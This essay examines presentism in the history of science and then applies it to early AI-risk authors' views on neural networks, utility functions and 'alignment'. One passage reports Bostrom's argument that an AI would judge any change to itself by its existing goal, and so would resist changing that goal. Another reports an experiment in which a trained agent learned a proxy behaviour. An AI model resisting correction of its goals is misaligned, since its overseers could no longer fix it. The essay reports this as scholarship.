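Charles Darwin's theory of heredity shows both the use and the danger of presentism. In 1868 Darwin suggested that cells throughout the body throw off tiny particles he called gemmules. He thought these collected in the reproductive organs and later developed into the corresponding parts of the offspring. A historian can helpfully say that Darwin proposed a material carrier of heredity, although Darwin did not use those words.

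Hull uses Darwin's term "gemmule" to illustrate how a later meaning can mislead. Reading it as an old word for "gene" would be a mistake. In Darwin's theory, gemmules travelled from parts of the body such as an arm to the reproductive organs, which genes do not do, so a change in the arm during life could in principle reach the next generation. In 1871 Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and then breeding them. The offspring showed no sign of the donors' colour. A reader who thinks gemmules were genes will not understand why Galton expected a transfusion to matter.

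Loison calls the misuse of descriptive presentism "anachronism". Becerra Batán explains this as failing to separate past people's categories from the historian's. Jardine would count even the helpful sentence about a carrier of heredity as a benign anachronism.

### Causal-narrative presentism

Causal-narrative presentism uses events from after the period under study to identify causes and give perspective to the story. For example, Gregor Mendel published his experiments with peas in 1866, and few people noticed. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results and referred to Mendel, whose paper then became a founding text of genetics.

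A historian who used only what people knew in 1866 would have little reason to write more than a line about Mendel. One who knows that biologists took up his paper in 1900 can ask why earlier readers made so little of it and what had changed. Part of the answer may be that biologists had by then learned a great deal about chromosomes and cell division. Nobody in 1866 could have described these changes, because most of them had not happened yet.

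The matching misuse is the first of two that Loison calls Whiggism. It presents science as moving in a straight line towards present-day truth, as if that had been its purpose. In a Whig version of this story, Mendel sets out to found genetics and his contemporaries are too blind to understand him. But Mendel presented his work as a study of plant hybrids, a subject with its own literature and problems, such as whether crosses could produce new species. The events of 1900 explain why people still read Mendel, but they are not evidence of what he was trying to do.

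A history can also be aimed at the present without being a story of progress. Hellerma (2025), in *Kas ajalugu tohib olla olevikukeskne?* ("May history be present-centred?"), recalls T. G. Ashplant and Adrian Wilson's criticism of Philippe Ariès's 1960 history of childhood. Ariès admired the sociable life of the Middle Ages and saw the modern, child-centred family as a decline from it. Ashplant and Wilson objected that he had defined the medieval family mainly by its lack of modern features, some of which medieval sources do show. Loison's description of the misuse, at least as Becerra Batán gives it, covers only stories of progress towards the truth, but Ariès's history has much the same fault even though it favours the past over the present.

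The boundary between this form and descriptive presentism is also unclear. Chang connects this form with explanations that past people would not have accepted, such as the historian Paul Forman's claim that German physicists of the 1920s gave up causality under pressure from the surrounding culture. Forman's explanation may use a sociologist's concepts, but it does not depend on anything that happened after the 1920s. On Loison's wording, it is hard to say which of the two forms it belongs to.

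### Normative presentism

Normative presentism uses present concepts to identify the obstacles that earlier concepts faced and the limits of what they could explain. The philosopher and historian Georges Canguilhem did this in his 1955 book on the concept of the reflex. *The tribunal of philosophy and its norms* (Chimisso, 2003) examines the book in detail.

In a reflex, a stimulus sends a signal along the nerves to the spinal cord or brain, and a signal returns to a muscle without the person deciding to move. Historians had often credited René Descartes with the first coherent version of this idea, because he explained involuntary movements mechanically. In his account, the heart heats the blood, and the most active parts of the blood, the "animal spirits", go to the brain. When an object touches the body, it pulls on a nerve, which opens pores in the brain. Spirits then flow out through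 the nerves and inflate the muscles.

Canguilhem compared Descartes's account with the modern concept of the reflex and found that it lacked the idea of reflection. Descartes's spirits flow only outward from the brain. The inward action is a tug on a cord, so no spirits come in that could be reflected back. Canguilhem found the concept instead in the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Willis, who thought that spirits moved along the nerves in both directions and compared their return to reflected light and to an echo.

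Willis also believed that life was a kind of light, a theory that nobody now accepts. Canguilhem thought historians had overlooked him for this reason, because they assumed that a sound concept could not come from an unsound theory and that only mechanistic theories had produced useful results in biology. Here Canguilhem used a modern standard to correct a Whiggish story, moving credit from an author who seemed modern to one who did not.

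Normative presentism goes wrong when a historian treats present science as the truth and therefore as the absolute standard, so past science can only be an immature version of it. Loison also calls this Whiggism. It is a different fault from telling history as if it were heading toward the present, and either can occur alone. For example, a historian could describe past theories as unrelated, with no progress between them, and still judge each one right or wrong by a current textbook.

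### Critical presentism and its French sources

Loison's own proposal, critical presentism, is meant to keep the judgement but drop the absolute standard. Present science may judge past science, but the past may also be used to criticise the present and even to suggest new theories. In Chang's example of the latter, the physicist Ernst Mach saw from studying the history of mechanics that Newton's absolute space and time were unnecessary. He then argued for a relational theory of space, which helped Albert Einstein towards relativity. Chang notes that Loison requires us to admit that the dominant science of our own day is neither the only possible science nor, in Canguilhem's phrase, "the truth of always".

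Loison finds this attitude in French historical epistemology, which studies how scientific concepts and standards of knowledge change, and above all in Canguilhem's work. Canguilhem took much of it from Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), a philosopher of physics and chemistry. Bachelard called the history of science "essentially a judged history", and thought historians had to know present science to judge its past properly.

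Bachelard's reason was that scientists keep reorganising what they inherit. When they adopt a new theory, they reject part of the old one and reinterpret the rest. The resulting history is "recurrent", meaning that it has to be rewritten from the new position each time science changes. Bachelard called the parts that scientists still recognise "sanctioned history" and the parts they have given up, such as phlogiston, "lapsed history". Joseph Black's eighteenth-century work on specific heat is sanctioned because physicists still use the concept, although they have dropped the belief, common in his time, that heat is a fluid.

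Bachelard's approach resembles Whig history but has a different aim, as Simons explains in *Obligation to Judge or Judging Obligations*. Bachelard wanted students to recognize and avoid "epistemological obstacles", habits of thought that block knowledge. Alchemists, for example, thought of metals as male and female and of mixing them as copulation, and Bachelard thought that no chemistry could develop on this basis. He did not think that the past had been heading for the present. Whig histories tend to make current theories look self-evident, which hides how hard it was to get past ideas like the alchemists'.

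Bachelard's scheme leaves lapsed science with hardly any history of its own. He thought the desires and fantasies behind failed doctrines were always much the same, and he compared their study to palaeontology. Setting work aside as non-science can also protect present science from criticism. Contingent Magazine's *They Thought What?* (2026) does not discuss Loison, but it makes this objection to people who dismiss discredited practices as unscientific. They imply that true science has always been beyond reproach, although major museums still hold the remains of people whom racial science used against their will. Critical presentism can meet the objection only if historians treat lapsed work as part of what present science is responsible for.

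Canguilhem gave a further argument for judging. In his lecture *The Object of the History of Science*, he distinguished what a science studies from what its history studies. Crystallographers study crystals, which exist in nature, while historians of crystallography study what people have said about crystals and have to decide which of these statements belong to the subject. Canguilhem thought this decision required a norm taken from the present discipline. In his example of botany, which Chimisso gives, historians without a norm of their own would have to count as botanical whatever people once called botanical, although eighteenth-century botany is not necessarily the past of modern botany.

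This argument shows that historians need some principle of selection, but not that the principle has to come from present science. A historian could instead study everyone who taught botany at a university in 1750. That would be a history of an institution rather than of a concept, which may be why Canguilhem did not consider it enough.

In the same lecture Canguilhem attacked the search for precursors. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus put the sun at the centre some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, and people often call him Copernicus's precursor. Canguilhem objected that moving the centre changes much else, including the size of the universe and the meaning of "up" and "down". Copernicus worked out a whole system that included these changes, and his idea is Copernican because of its place in that system. Calling Aristarchus a precursor takes him out of his own setting and puts him into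 another. Canguilhem thought that historians should check that two thinkers belong to the same line of inquiry before linking them.

This is hard to reconcile with what Canguilhem said about Willis. Aristarchus does not count as a forerunner, because a concept depends on the system around it, yet Willis counts as a stage in the history of the reflex even though his concept belonged to a theory of life as light. One could answer that the two-way movement of spirits can be understood without the theory of light, while "the sun is at the centre" means little without an astronomy. That may be true, but it has to be argued for each concept and does not follow from Canguilhem's warning about precursors.

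### Where does the standard come from?

Anyone who uses present science to judge the past has to ask what gives it that authority. In his book on the reflex, Canguilhem uses the current concept as the standard, and Chimisso observes that he does not discuss how physiologists arrived at it. He had already given a more complicated answer in his history of norms, *The Normal and the Pathological*, whose first part dates from 1943.

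The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard treated disease as a difference of quantity. For example, everyone has some sugar in the blood, and a diabetic has more. Canguilhem replied that no measurement or average can establish which states are illnesses. Medicine exists because people suffer and want to be rid of some conditions, and what they expect of a healthy life depends partly on their society. The norms of medicine therefore come from what he called "life", which includes people's values as well as their biology. Chimisso concludes that the standard in Canguilhem's histories comes directly from science and indirectly from the social and biological life behind it.

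This matters a great deal in a history of mental illness, because a change in values can change which conditions doctors treat as illnesses. A historian who judges the psychiatry of 1850 by today's diagnoses is therefore judging it partly by today's values, and should say so. It matters little in a history of the reflex, because experiments can show whether signals travel both ways along the nerves.

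Hélène Metzger, a historian of chemistry who worked in Paris in the 1920s and 1930s, instead looked for norms within the period she studied. She asked why alchemists kept trying to turn lead into gold despite constant failure. According to Chimisso, her answer was that they thought lead was related to gold as an infant is to an adult. They had not yet achieved the change, but their failures gave them no strong reason to think it impossible. By this standard the alchemists were fairly reasonable. They were also wrong, but Metzger did not think it was her job to give good and bad marks.

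Chang has historians judge past science by their own standards. He wants to recover promising lines of research that scientists abandoned, and current science is a poor guide to these because it was built by the scientists who abandoned them. Becerra Batán quotes him as saying that what counts is "my present", not that of orthodox professional scientists. This gives historians more freedom than Bachelard allowed, but they must defend their standards themselves instead of just citing a textbook.

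Simons sees a deeper conflict between two principles in French philosophy of science. French philosophers of science have generally held that philosophy should learn from what scientists do and not impose its categories on science, and many have also held that the historian must judge. Bachelard accepted both principles, but judging science makes it harder to avoid imposing philosophical categories on it. His belief that science becomes rational by purging itself of imagination looks more like a philosopher's ideal than something he learned from scientists.

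Two later French thinkers raised objections of this kind. Michel Serres, who wrote his thesis under Bachelard, complained that Bachelard presented non-Euclidean geometry as new when mathematicians had already moved on to topology and modern algebra. So a historian who judges by "present science" may be using the science of an earlier generation. Bruno Latour found no break between scientific and ordinary thinking in his laboratory fieldwork. He thought people use the word "irrational" to discredit opponents. He also argued that deciding beforehand which side was right changes the kind of explanation a writer gives.

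Simons prefers a solution from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who distinguishes scientists' obligations from their requirements. Experimenters are obliged to account properly for the phenomena they study, and they may say that they require independence from the public to do so. Stengers accepts the obligation but thinks outsiders may dispute the requirement. Her distinction is useful for judging how scientists organise their work and what they ask of society. But it does not help a historian decide whether Descartes had a concept of the reflex, so it mostly replaces Canguilhem's problem instead of solving it.

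### Can one history both describe and judge?

Canguilhem's practice fit poorly with Bachelard's theory. Chimisso (2015), in *Narrative and epistemology*, points out that for Bachelard there was no science before the end of the eighteenth century, and a concept could not be separated from the way of thinking that produced it. This view would have excluded Willis, with his imaginative theory of light, from the history of physiology, and ruled out the continuous story Canguilhem had already told.

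In the late 1960s Canguilhem introduced the category of "scientific ideology", which Chimisso interprets as an attempt to repair this. It covers two kinds of theory that are not science but belong to its history. Some deal with a subject before there is a science of it, such as the atomism of Democritus and Lucretius. They lacked the methods of science but shared its critical attitude towards superstition. Others borrow ideas from an existing science and apply them too broadly, as Herbert Spencer did when he extended ideas from embryology and biology to the whole of human experience.

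The new category lets historians describe failed theories at length without pretending they succeeded, but historians must still judge which theories were critical enough to include. Canguilhem left out religion and superstition, and a historian who thinks religious ideas helped shape early science would choose differently.

Chimisso also objects to the kind of history this approach produces. In her view, Canguilhem kept history simple so that it could serve his philosophy. He compared Descartes's and Willis's ideas but did not explain how those ideas had arisen or what in their societies supported them. She thinks he was interested in the present rather than the past.

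This is a fair description of his priorities, but it does not show that judging must spoil description. The claims in the reflex case depend on the modern standard to different degrees. Anyone can check in Descartes's writings, without relying on modern physiology, that his spirits flow only outward from the brain. Saying that his account lacks a condition for a reflex requires the modern concept. Saying that the modern concept descends from Willis requires evidence that later physiologists took it from him or from his readers. Chimisso notes that Canguilhem's case against Descartes rests on the internal logic of the theories, not on historical evidence. Such logic can show that two concepts are alike or different, but not that one came from the other.

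A history can therefore both describe and judge if readers can tell which claims depend on the present standard. It goes wrong when the standard affects the description, for example when a historian assumes that Descartes must have proposed an inward flow of spirits because a mechanist ought to have thought of one.

### How the four forms fit the threefold division

Loison's four forms only partly match the division into questions, descriptions and evaluations:

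| Form | What the historian takes from the present | Misuse | Place in the threefold division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Knowledge of nature | None listed | None of its own |
| Descriptive | Terms for explaining old ideas | Anachronism | Description in later terms |
| Causal-narrative | Knowledge of later events | A story aimed at the present | None of its own |
| Normative | Concepts that reveal earlier limits | Present science as absolute standard | Evaluation by later knowledge |

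The two forms that have no place in the threefold division both use later knowledge to explain the past. A historian who identifies the plague bacterium in a medieval grave is not restating anyone's ideas or judging anyone, and neither is a historian who uses the events of 1900 to ask what had changed since 1866. The threefold division therefore leaves out an important and often harmless use of the present, which Loison's scheme includes.

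Normative presentism concerns the scientific limits of past concepts, but people also judge the past morally, and none of the three misuses that Becerra Batán lists covers this. Hellerma quotes the historian Lynn Hunt's complaint that presentism encourages a feeling of moral superiority, since our ancestors always fall short of our standards. A historian could assess the limits of Aristotle's physics carefully and still feel morally superior to him because he defended slavery.

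The largest gap is present-centred questions, which have no form of their own in Becerra Batán's summary because all four forms concern how a historian answers a question. Causal-narrative presentism comes closest, since anyone who asks how genetics began already has the outcome in mind. But after a pandemic, a historian might ask how Avignon cared for its sick in 1348 and answer entirely from documents of that year. The University of Turku's *How to Approach History of Science Objectively?* notes that the historian Naomi Oreskes calls this kind of interest in the past "motivational presentism".

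Hellerma makes room for such questions by dividing the subject differently. He quotes Loison's remark about how to use presentism, which he considers a good description of the current debate, but he does not build on the four forms. He uses the Estonian word *olevikukesksus* (present-centredness) for the ways historians are tied to their own time, including their choice of topics and methods, and *olevikumeelsus* (present-mindedness) for the distortions that can result, such as anachronism and moralising. On this view, a historian can take a topic from the present without distorting the past, although Hellerma's examples show how easily the values that made the topic interesting can also shape the answer.

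## Can a question come from the present without deciding the answer?

Geologists and historians both study the past, but they learn opposite attitudes towards using the present to explain it. A geologist can study how an ancient sandstone formed by watching sand settle in a river. A historian who tried to explain the French Revolution by studying the Arab Spring would meet with scepticism, because Egypt in 2011 was very unlike France in 1789. In *Why I Am a Presentist*, Oreskes (2013) uses this contrast to argue that historians are right to be careful about their methods but should not be embarrassed that present concerns motivate their work.

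She rejects substantive presentism, the belief that the past was much like the present, and methodological presentism, the policy of studying present events to understand past ones. She defends only motivational presentism, the choice of a topic because it matters now, and thinks all historians practise it. For example, history departments in Canada often include specialists in Canadian history but not in Belgian history, which reflects where the historians live, not how much happened in either country.

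A present-day motive can also add to the evidence. Stanton Glantz, a statistician committed to tobacco control, made sure that a huge collection of tobacco industry documents was catalogued and open to other scholars. According to Oreskes, the collection also contains much about American business, politics and media, so historians with no interest in smoking can use it.

Oreskes admits that motives may spill over into methods, and thinks historians can deal with this "to a certain extent" by being aware of it. This is the weakest part of her case, because historians who know they care about a subject still don't know which of their sentences that concern has distorted. Hull's suggestion is more practical. He recommends reading historians from other cultures and times, because their biases are likely to differ from ours and people spot other historians' biases more easily than their own.

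Chang thinks historians could not shed the present even if they tried, and offers the slogan "Like funerals, history-writing is for the living." Chang also answers the objection that they should still get as far from the present as they can. Since historians cannot leave all of it behind, Chang argues, they have to choose which parts of their outlook to set aside, and they can only choose sensibly if they have said what they want the history for. This is a good answer, but it doesn't justify any particular use of the present, because any assumption a historian brings to the work may still be a mistake.

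### Choosing what led to the present

Historians who care about modern science have a topic, but they still have to decide which past activities belong to it. The dispute over the word "scientist" shows that a definition would help little. In 2003 Nick Tosh proposed organising the subject around past activities that helped produce modern science. These activities need not have been scientific themselves, just as a person's ancestors need not look like that person. An alchemist's furnace technique belongs to the history of chemistry if later chemists adopted it, even if alchemy was not a science.

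Virmajoki (2022), in *In Defense of Causal Presentism*, develops this proposal. He argues that it frees historians from having to define science across the centuries. They only have to point to the practices that count as science today, on which people largely agree, and then trace their causes. One of his examples is John Krige's study of how physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, came to announce the discovery of the W boson. The causes included personal trust, the equipment at hand and political pressure on an expensive laboratory. (Loison's causal-narrative form also uses later events to find causes, but Virmajoki uses them to decide what the subject is.)

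Historians still have to choose among causes after applying the causal test. The announcement at CERN also depended on a supply of electricity and on the invention of paper, but no one would include these in the history. Virmajoki accepts that the relevant causes vary with what one is trying to explain, so the historian's interests still partly determine which causes are included. He also accepts that historians must study more than they finally include, just as investigators of a car crash have to examine many factors that turn out to have had nothing to do with it.

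Abandoned research is a harder case. If a rival theory replaced it, the replacement is part of the causal history. But some research just faded away, and Virmajoki first replies that even this may have affected later science. He adds that historians are free to study anything else, although he would not call the result history of science. This protects his definition, but readers of a history that follows it might learn little about what else people were trying at the time.

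### When the categories come with the question

The best-known objection to this comes from Ashplant and Wilson (1988), in *Present-Centred History and the Problem of Historical Knowledge*. They call history "present-centred" when historians are constrained to start from the categories of their own time. They argue that these categories distort the reading of sources and draw attention to what the past lacked. They criticize Ariès's history of childhood for the second fault.

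For the first, they use Keith Thomas's *Religion and the Decline of Magic*, a study of belief in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England. Modern readers find belief in ghosts strange and Thomas Hobbes's doubts sensible. Historians who share this reaction will look for the causes of the belief but assume that any clear-headed person would doubt, even though doubt also has causes. More research may not correct this mistake, because historians who think doubt needs no explanation have no reason to look for one. Bouterse finds the example convincing but the general conclusion too pessimistic, since sources can also contradict historians' expectations.

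Tosh replied that the criteria historians use to choose their material need not affect how they then investigate it. This is a claim about what is possible, while Ashplant and Wilson describe what tends to happen, so both may be right. Ashplant and Wilson cite a 1984 study in which David Cannadine distinguished four periods in a century of writing about the English industrial revolution and linked each to the economy of its day. Historians wrote optimistic accounts during the boom of the 1950s and 1960s, for example. Historians in all four periods had chosen the same topic, so the topic cannot have fixed their findings. But the present still influenced those findings, perhaps through what each generation expected of economic growth.

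Ashplant and Wilson hold that some interpretations of the past are more reliable than others, which means that evidence can count against a historian's expectations. Gangl makes the same point against the historian Kevin Gannon, who had written that present concerns "absolutely" shape historical interpretation. If they did, historians could never be surprised by what they found in a document.

Tosh's reply fails for one kind of claim. A historian who selects certain texts may still describe each one accurately, but the selection can decide in advance what the historian concludes about the period as a whole. Percival Willughby, who attended births in seventeenth-century England, recorded many midwives' blunders in his book of observations. Midwives and families usually sent for a man like him only when a labour had gone badly wrong. His individual reports may all be accurate, but they cannot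 show that midwives in general were incompetent, because they leave out the ordinary births. To avoid this kind of error, Ashplant and Wilson ask how a source came into being before deciding what it is evidence of, as they did with Willughby's book.

### Sentences that no witness could have written

Historians also refer to later events within single sentences, as in Danto's narrative sentence about the birth of the author of the *Principia*. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is another example. A witness in Prague that May could have seen Protestant nobles throw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a castle window, and recorded every detail, but could not have known that a thirty-year war was beginning.

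Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who learns of every event as it happens and writes it down at once. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War began that year, because that is true only if the war lasted until 1648. The statement is still true, and it doesn't attribute knowledge of the future to anyone.

Such sentences are very common. Haddock notes in *Danto's Dialectic* that Danto's definition includes every statement that one event caused another, even "the striking of the match caused the lighting of the match". A historian who refused to use such sentences would have to give up causal explanation.

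*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why people at the time may be unable to describe an event as later writers do. In Prague in 1618, the outcome had not happened yet. In other cases, what later writers describe is already there, but the observers lack the concept. Charles Darwin went to north Wales in 1831 with the geologist Adam Sedgwick to look for fossils, and neither noticed the scored rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than that valley. We can say that Darwin overlooked something, even if we don't blame him for it, but we can't say the same of the chronicler in Prague.

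Narrative sentences can still mislead by what they suggest. "Four years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, Yudkowsky criticised the enthusiasm for neural networks" is true, and he could not have written it in 2008. But it suggests that his criticism was a forecast, and readers can only check whether it was by reading what he wrote.

### What early AI risk authors said about neural networks

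The question of what these authors said about neural networks allows for praise, hostility, indifference or silence, and dated texts can answer it.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) lists neural networks among the designs that researchers had explored, along with genetic algorithms, theorem provers, expert systems and others. He says that his arguments apply to any of them if the system is powerful enough, so he did not need to guess which design would succeed.

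Yudkowsky had a great deal to say. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, tells of army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on photographs the researchers had held back, but no better than chance in the army's own tests. It turned out that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (The writer Gwern Branwen later searched for the origin of this story and concluded that it is probably a legend.)

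In the same chapter, Yudkowsky objects that neural networks are opaque because users cannot tell how the networks reach their decisions. He adds that the people who developed neural networks had not been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He discusses neural networks alongside evolutionary programming, which improves programs by random variation and selection. He feared that researchers would develop mature, powerful techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but were useless for building a safe one.

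His blog essays from late 2008 have another target. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he complains that outsiders assume every AI researcher must work on either logic-based systems or neural networks. *Failure by Analogy* attacks the argument that neural networks should succeed because they are like the brain. He says a standard network resembles biology about as much "as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he recalls a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that it is bad not to understand your own AI.

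In the essays, Yudkowsky rejects a particular reason for expecting neural networks to succeed and shows that he does not want to use them, but this is not the same as predicting that they would fail. In the chapter, he warns about techniques of a certain kind without saying that neural networks would be the ones to lead to advanced AI. A writer would therefore go too far by using the essays to claim that he dismissed the technology that was about to transform his field, or by using the chapter to claim the opposite, that he foresaw powerful networks that nobody understood.

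It also helps to ask how the texts came to be written. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for a book on global catastrophes, whose readers needed a vivid example of a technical failure. He wrote the essays for a blog, around the time of a long debate there with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. He was partly arguing about what counts as a good reason to expect progress. These circumstances may explain some of the difference in emphasis.

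Other writers were more favourable to machine learning, the wider field of programs that learn from data. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that what they learned should supply the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky's chapter criticises this plan. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of very intelligent machines in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which became a leading developer of neural networks.

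Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned to opacity in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter they circulated in 2011. They imagine a bank whose program for judging mortgage applications discriminates by race. If the program is a complicated neural network, they say, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. A program based on decision trees, which sort cases by a series of explicit tests, would be easier to inspect.

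Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses neural networks more calmly. Its opening chapter describes how they helped revive AI after the disappointments of rule-based systems. Bostrom writes that they could learn from examples and that slight damage made them only slightly worse, while older programs tended to crash. He adds that many neural networks can be understood as performing a kind of statistical calculation, which places them in a larger family of methods. In the next chapter, he says that any system meant to reach general intelligence would have to have the ability to learn as part of its core design.

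The claim that early authors "ignored" neural networks is therefore false, at least of these authors, who also differed in their views of such networks. A reader who began with that claim would have to give it up after reading the texts, as should be possible when a question leaves its answer open.

The question can still distort the result, as Willughby's book does. A page of quotations about neural networks makes the subject look like a preoccupation of these authors. *Superintelligence* spends only a few pages on the history of neural networks, but whole chapters on how quickly an AI might become powerful and how people might control it. An accurate answer has to include how little space the topic takes up as well as what the authors said about it.

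### "Why did they fail to foresee language models?"

This question has the same present-day motive, but it assumes part of its answer, namely that the authors did not foresee language models and should have. Anyone who accepts the wording can only look for causes of this failure, such as too much interest in logic or too little contact with machine learning researchers.

A historian can check the first assumption in parts. Nobody in 2008 described ChatGPT, but some of the ideas behind it were already circulating. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's thesis, launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. To compress text well, a program has to predict well which characters come next, and Hutter thought this required something like intelligence. Language models also learn by predicting text. The prize was far from a forecast of ChatGPT, but a historian who has already decided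 there was nothing to find is unlikely to look at it.

A duty to foresee would need a separate argument for each author. Omohundro meant his reasoning to hold for any design, so he owed his readers no forecast about which design would win. Yudkowsky gave advice on which techniques were suitable for safe AI, so it is more reasonable to ask whether he considered the likely ones. Danto's point about witnesses does not settle the matter. It shows that nobody in 2008 could have known that they were living fourteen years before ChatGPT, but people can still make forecasts, with better or worse reasons. (Whether these authors' forecasts were good is a different question.)

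Explaining why early AI risk authors did not foresee ChatGPT also requires comparing them with other people at the time. If machine learning researchers in 2008 did not expect ChatGPT either, a habit peculiar to AI risk authors cannot be the whole explanation. The loaded question omits this comparison and so presents a limit that most people shared as a fault of AI risk authors.

It also encourages the kind of history that Ashplant and Wilson complained about, because the historian ends up looking for what the texts lack. A better question would be "What did these authors expect the first powerful AI systems to be like?" It comes from the same curiosity, but the historian has to answer it by reporting what is in the texts. It also allows for the answer that some of them had no definite expectation.

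### What a search for familiar debates leaves out

Each author is in this case because they wrote about advanced AI endangering people, or about closely related problems. Choosing authors this way makes sense for tracing where present worries about AI come from. It is a poor way to find out what people in the 2000s thought about making machines behave well, because other researchers were working on that under the name of machine ethics.

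In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked how to build moral decision-making into the limited systems that engineers were already making or soon would be. They compared "top-down" designs, which apply explicit ethical principles, with "bottom-up" designs, which acquire moral behaviour through learning or simulated evolution. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had by then built a program for a common medical dilemma, whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program used cases that an ethicist had already judged to learn a rule for choosing between the two.

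Whether readers find this work relevant depends on the debate they have in mind. Those looking for early versions of today's arguments about superintelligence may pass over it, because it concerns hospital software and seldom mentions catastrophe. Readers who want to know how to give a machine moral principles might well start with it and find Omohundro irrelevant.

Tosh's and Virmajoki's criterion would select earlier work that helped to produce current research on AI safety, even if it looked nothing like that research. It might still leave out much of machine ethics if later AI safety researchers made little use of it. For a claim about what people thought at the time, it is best to select texts by date and by who was in contact with whom. That would bring the two literatures together, since Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, discussed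 machine ethics at length in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012).

The omission affects even the question about neural networks. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published experiments in which he trained small neural networks to classify acts as morally acceptable or unacceptable. Each case described someone killing another person or allowing that person to die, along with a motive or a consequence. Guarini wanted to know whether a system could learn to make such judgements from examples, without explicit moral rules. A survey limited to authors who warned of catastrophe would miss these experiments, although they are among the most direct evidence of what people then hoped neural networks could do in ethics.

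## Which present-day AI terms fit the earlier texts?

"Neural network" was already an ordinary term in 2001, so historians can search the early texts for it. Much of today's vocabulary for AI risk came later. Describing a text from the early 2000s with "alignment", "reward hacking" or "inner alignment" means translating it into later terms, so the working test for later concepts applies each time.

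Most mistranslations happen because early authors usually imagined an AI whose goals somebody had designed, whereas developers now train systems without specifying the goals those systems end up with, if any.

### Designed goals and learned dispositions

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with such a function considers each action *a* open to it, multiplies the value of every possible outcome *o* by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total:

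EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The probabilities P stand for what the agent believes, and U stands for what it is trying to bring about. As the agent learns about the world, P changes and U stays the same. Yudkowsky (2004) described this design in a message to SL4, a mailing list he had founded. He wrote that for an AI that turns everything into paperclips, "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". He contrasted it with "reinforcement on neural nets", which does not cleanly separate an agent's model of the world from its calculation of utility.

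Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, recommended a design of the same general kind, in which a superintelligence would have a "declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He reasoned that such a system would judge any change to itself by the goal it already had, so a system that wanted to help people would not choose to become one that didn't. He added that this argument need not hold for humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal.

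In training, by contrast, developers let a neural network act, score what it does, and adjust the strengths of its connections to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is part of the training program, and nothing in the procedure writes it into the network as a goal. The network ends up with dispositions that earned high scores in the situations it was trained on.

In a video-game experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but the agent had learned a different behaviour that happened to earn the same reward during training. An agent with a written utility function that counted coins would have had no such reason to run past the coin.

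Real systems can combine both designs. DeepMind's programmers specified what counts as winning at chess for AlphaZero, its game-playing system, and the system learned through training to estimate which positions are promising.

Early authors did not all assume a written goal either. In June 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing about Hibbard's plan to train machines to recognise happiness. They disagreed about whether the dangers Yudkowsky saw in it applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general or only to one version. *Re: Posthuman mind control*, a mailing-list message of February 1999, says that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". A historian therefore has to check what each author assumed.

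### "Alignment" for Friendly AI

"Friendly AI" is an actors' category. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant outward behaviour, and said the term did not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship instincts.

He also used the term for a way of building AI. His glossary calls an AI "unFriendly" if its makers did not design it on Friendly AI principles. An AI that treated people well by luck would be Friendly by the first definition and unFriendly by the second, so a single modern word is unlikely to capture both uses.

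"Alignment" took on its present sense around 2014. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda appeared that year, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The word needed little explanation by June 2018, when Everitt and Hutter wrote in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that people often consider value alignment a critical part of safe AI.

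Yudkowsky himself adopted the word. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), he defined an aligned AI broadly as one "where you can say what it's trying to do". He then distinguished the narrow aim of getting an AI to do something like cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world from the ambitious aim of getting it to do the right thing and bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation.

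Calling Yudkowsky's 2001 work "alignment" shows readers that he kept returning to much the same problem under different names. But the term also implies the narrow aim, which he was not pursuing in 2001. At that time he described a "truly perfect Friendly AI" that would act rightly even if all its programmers were mistaken about what was right. He presented this as an ideal to keep in mind when starting a design, but he expected real Friendly AI to respect its programmers' intentions, including any intention that it should become independent of them.

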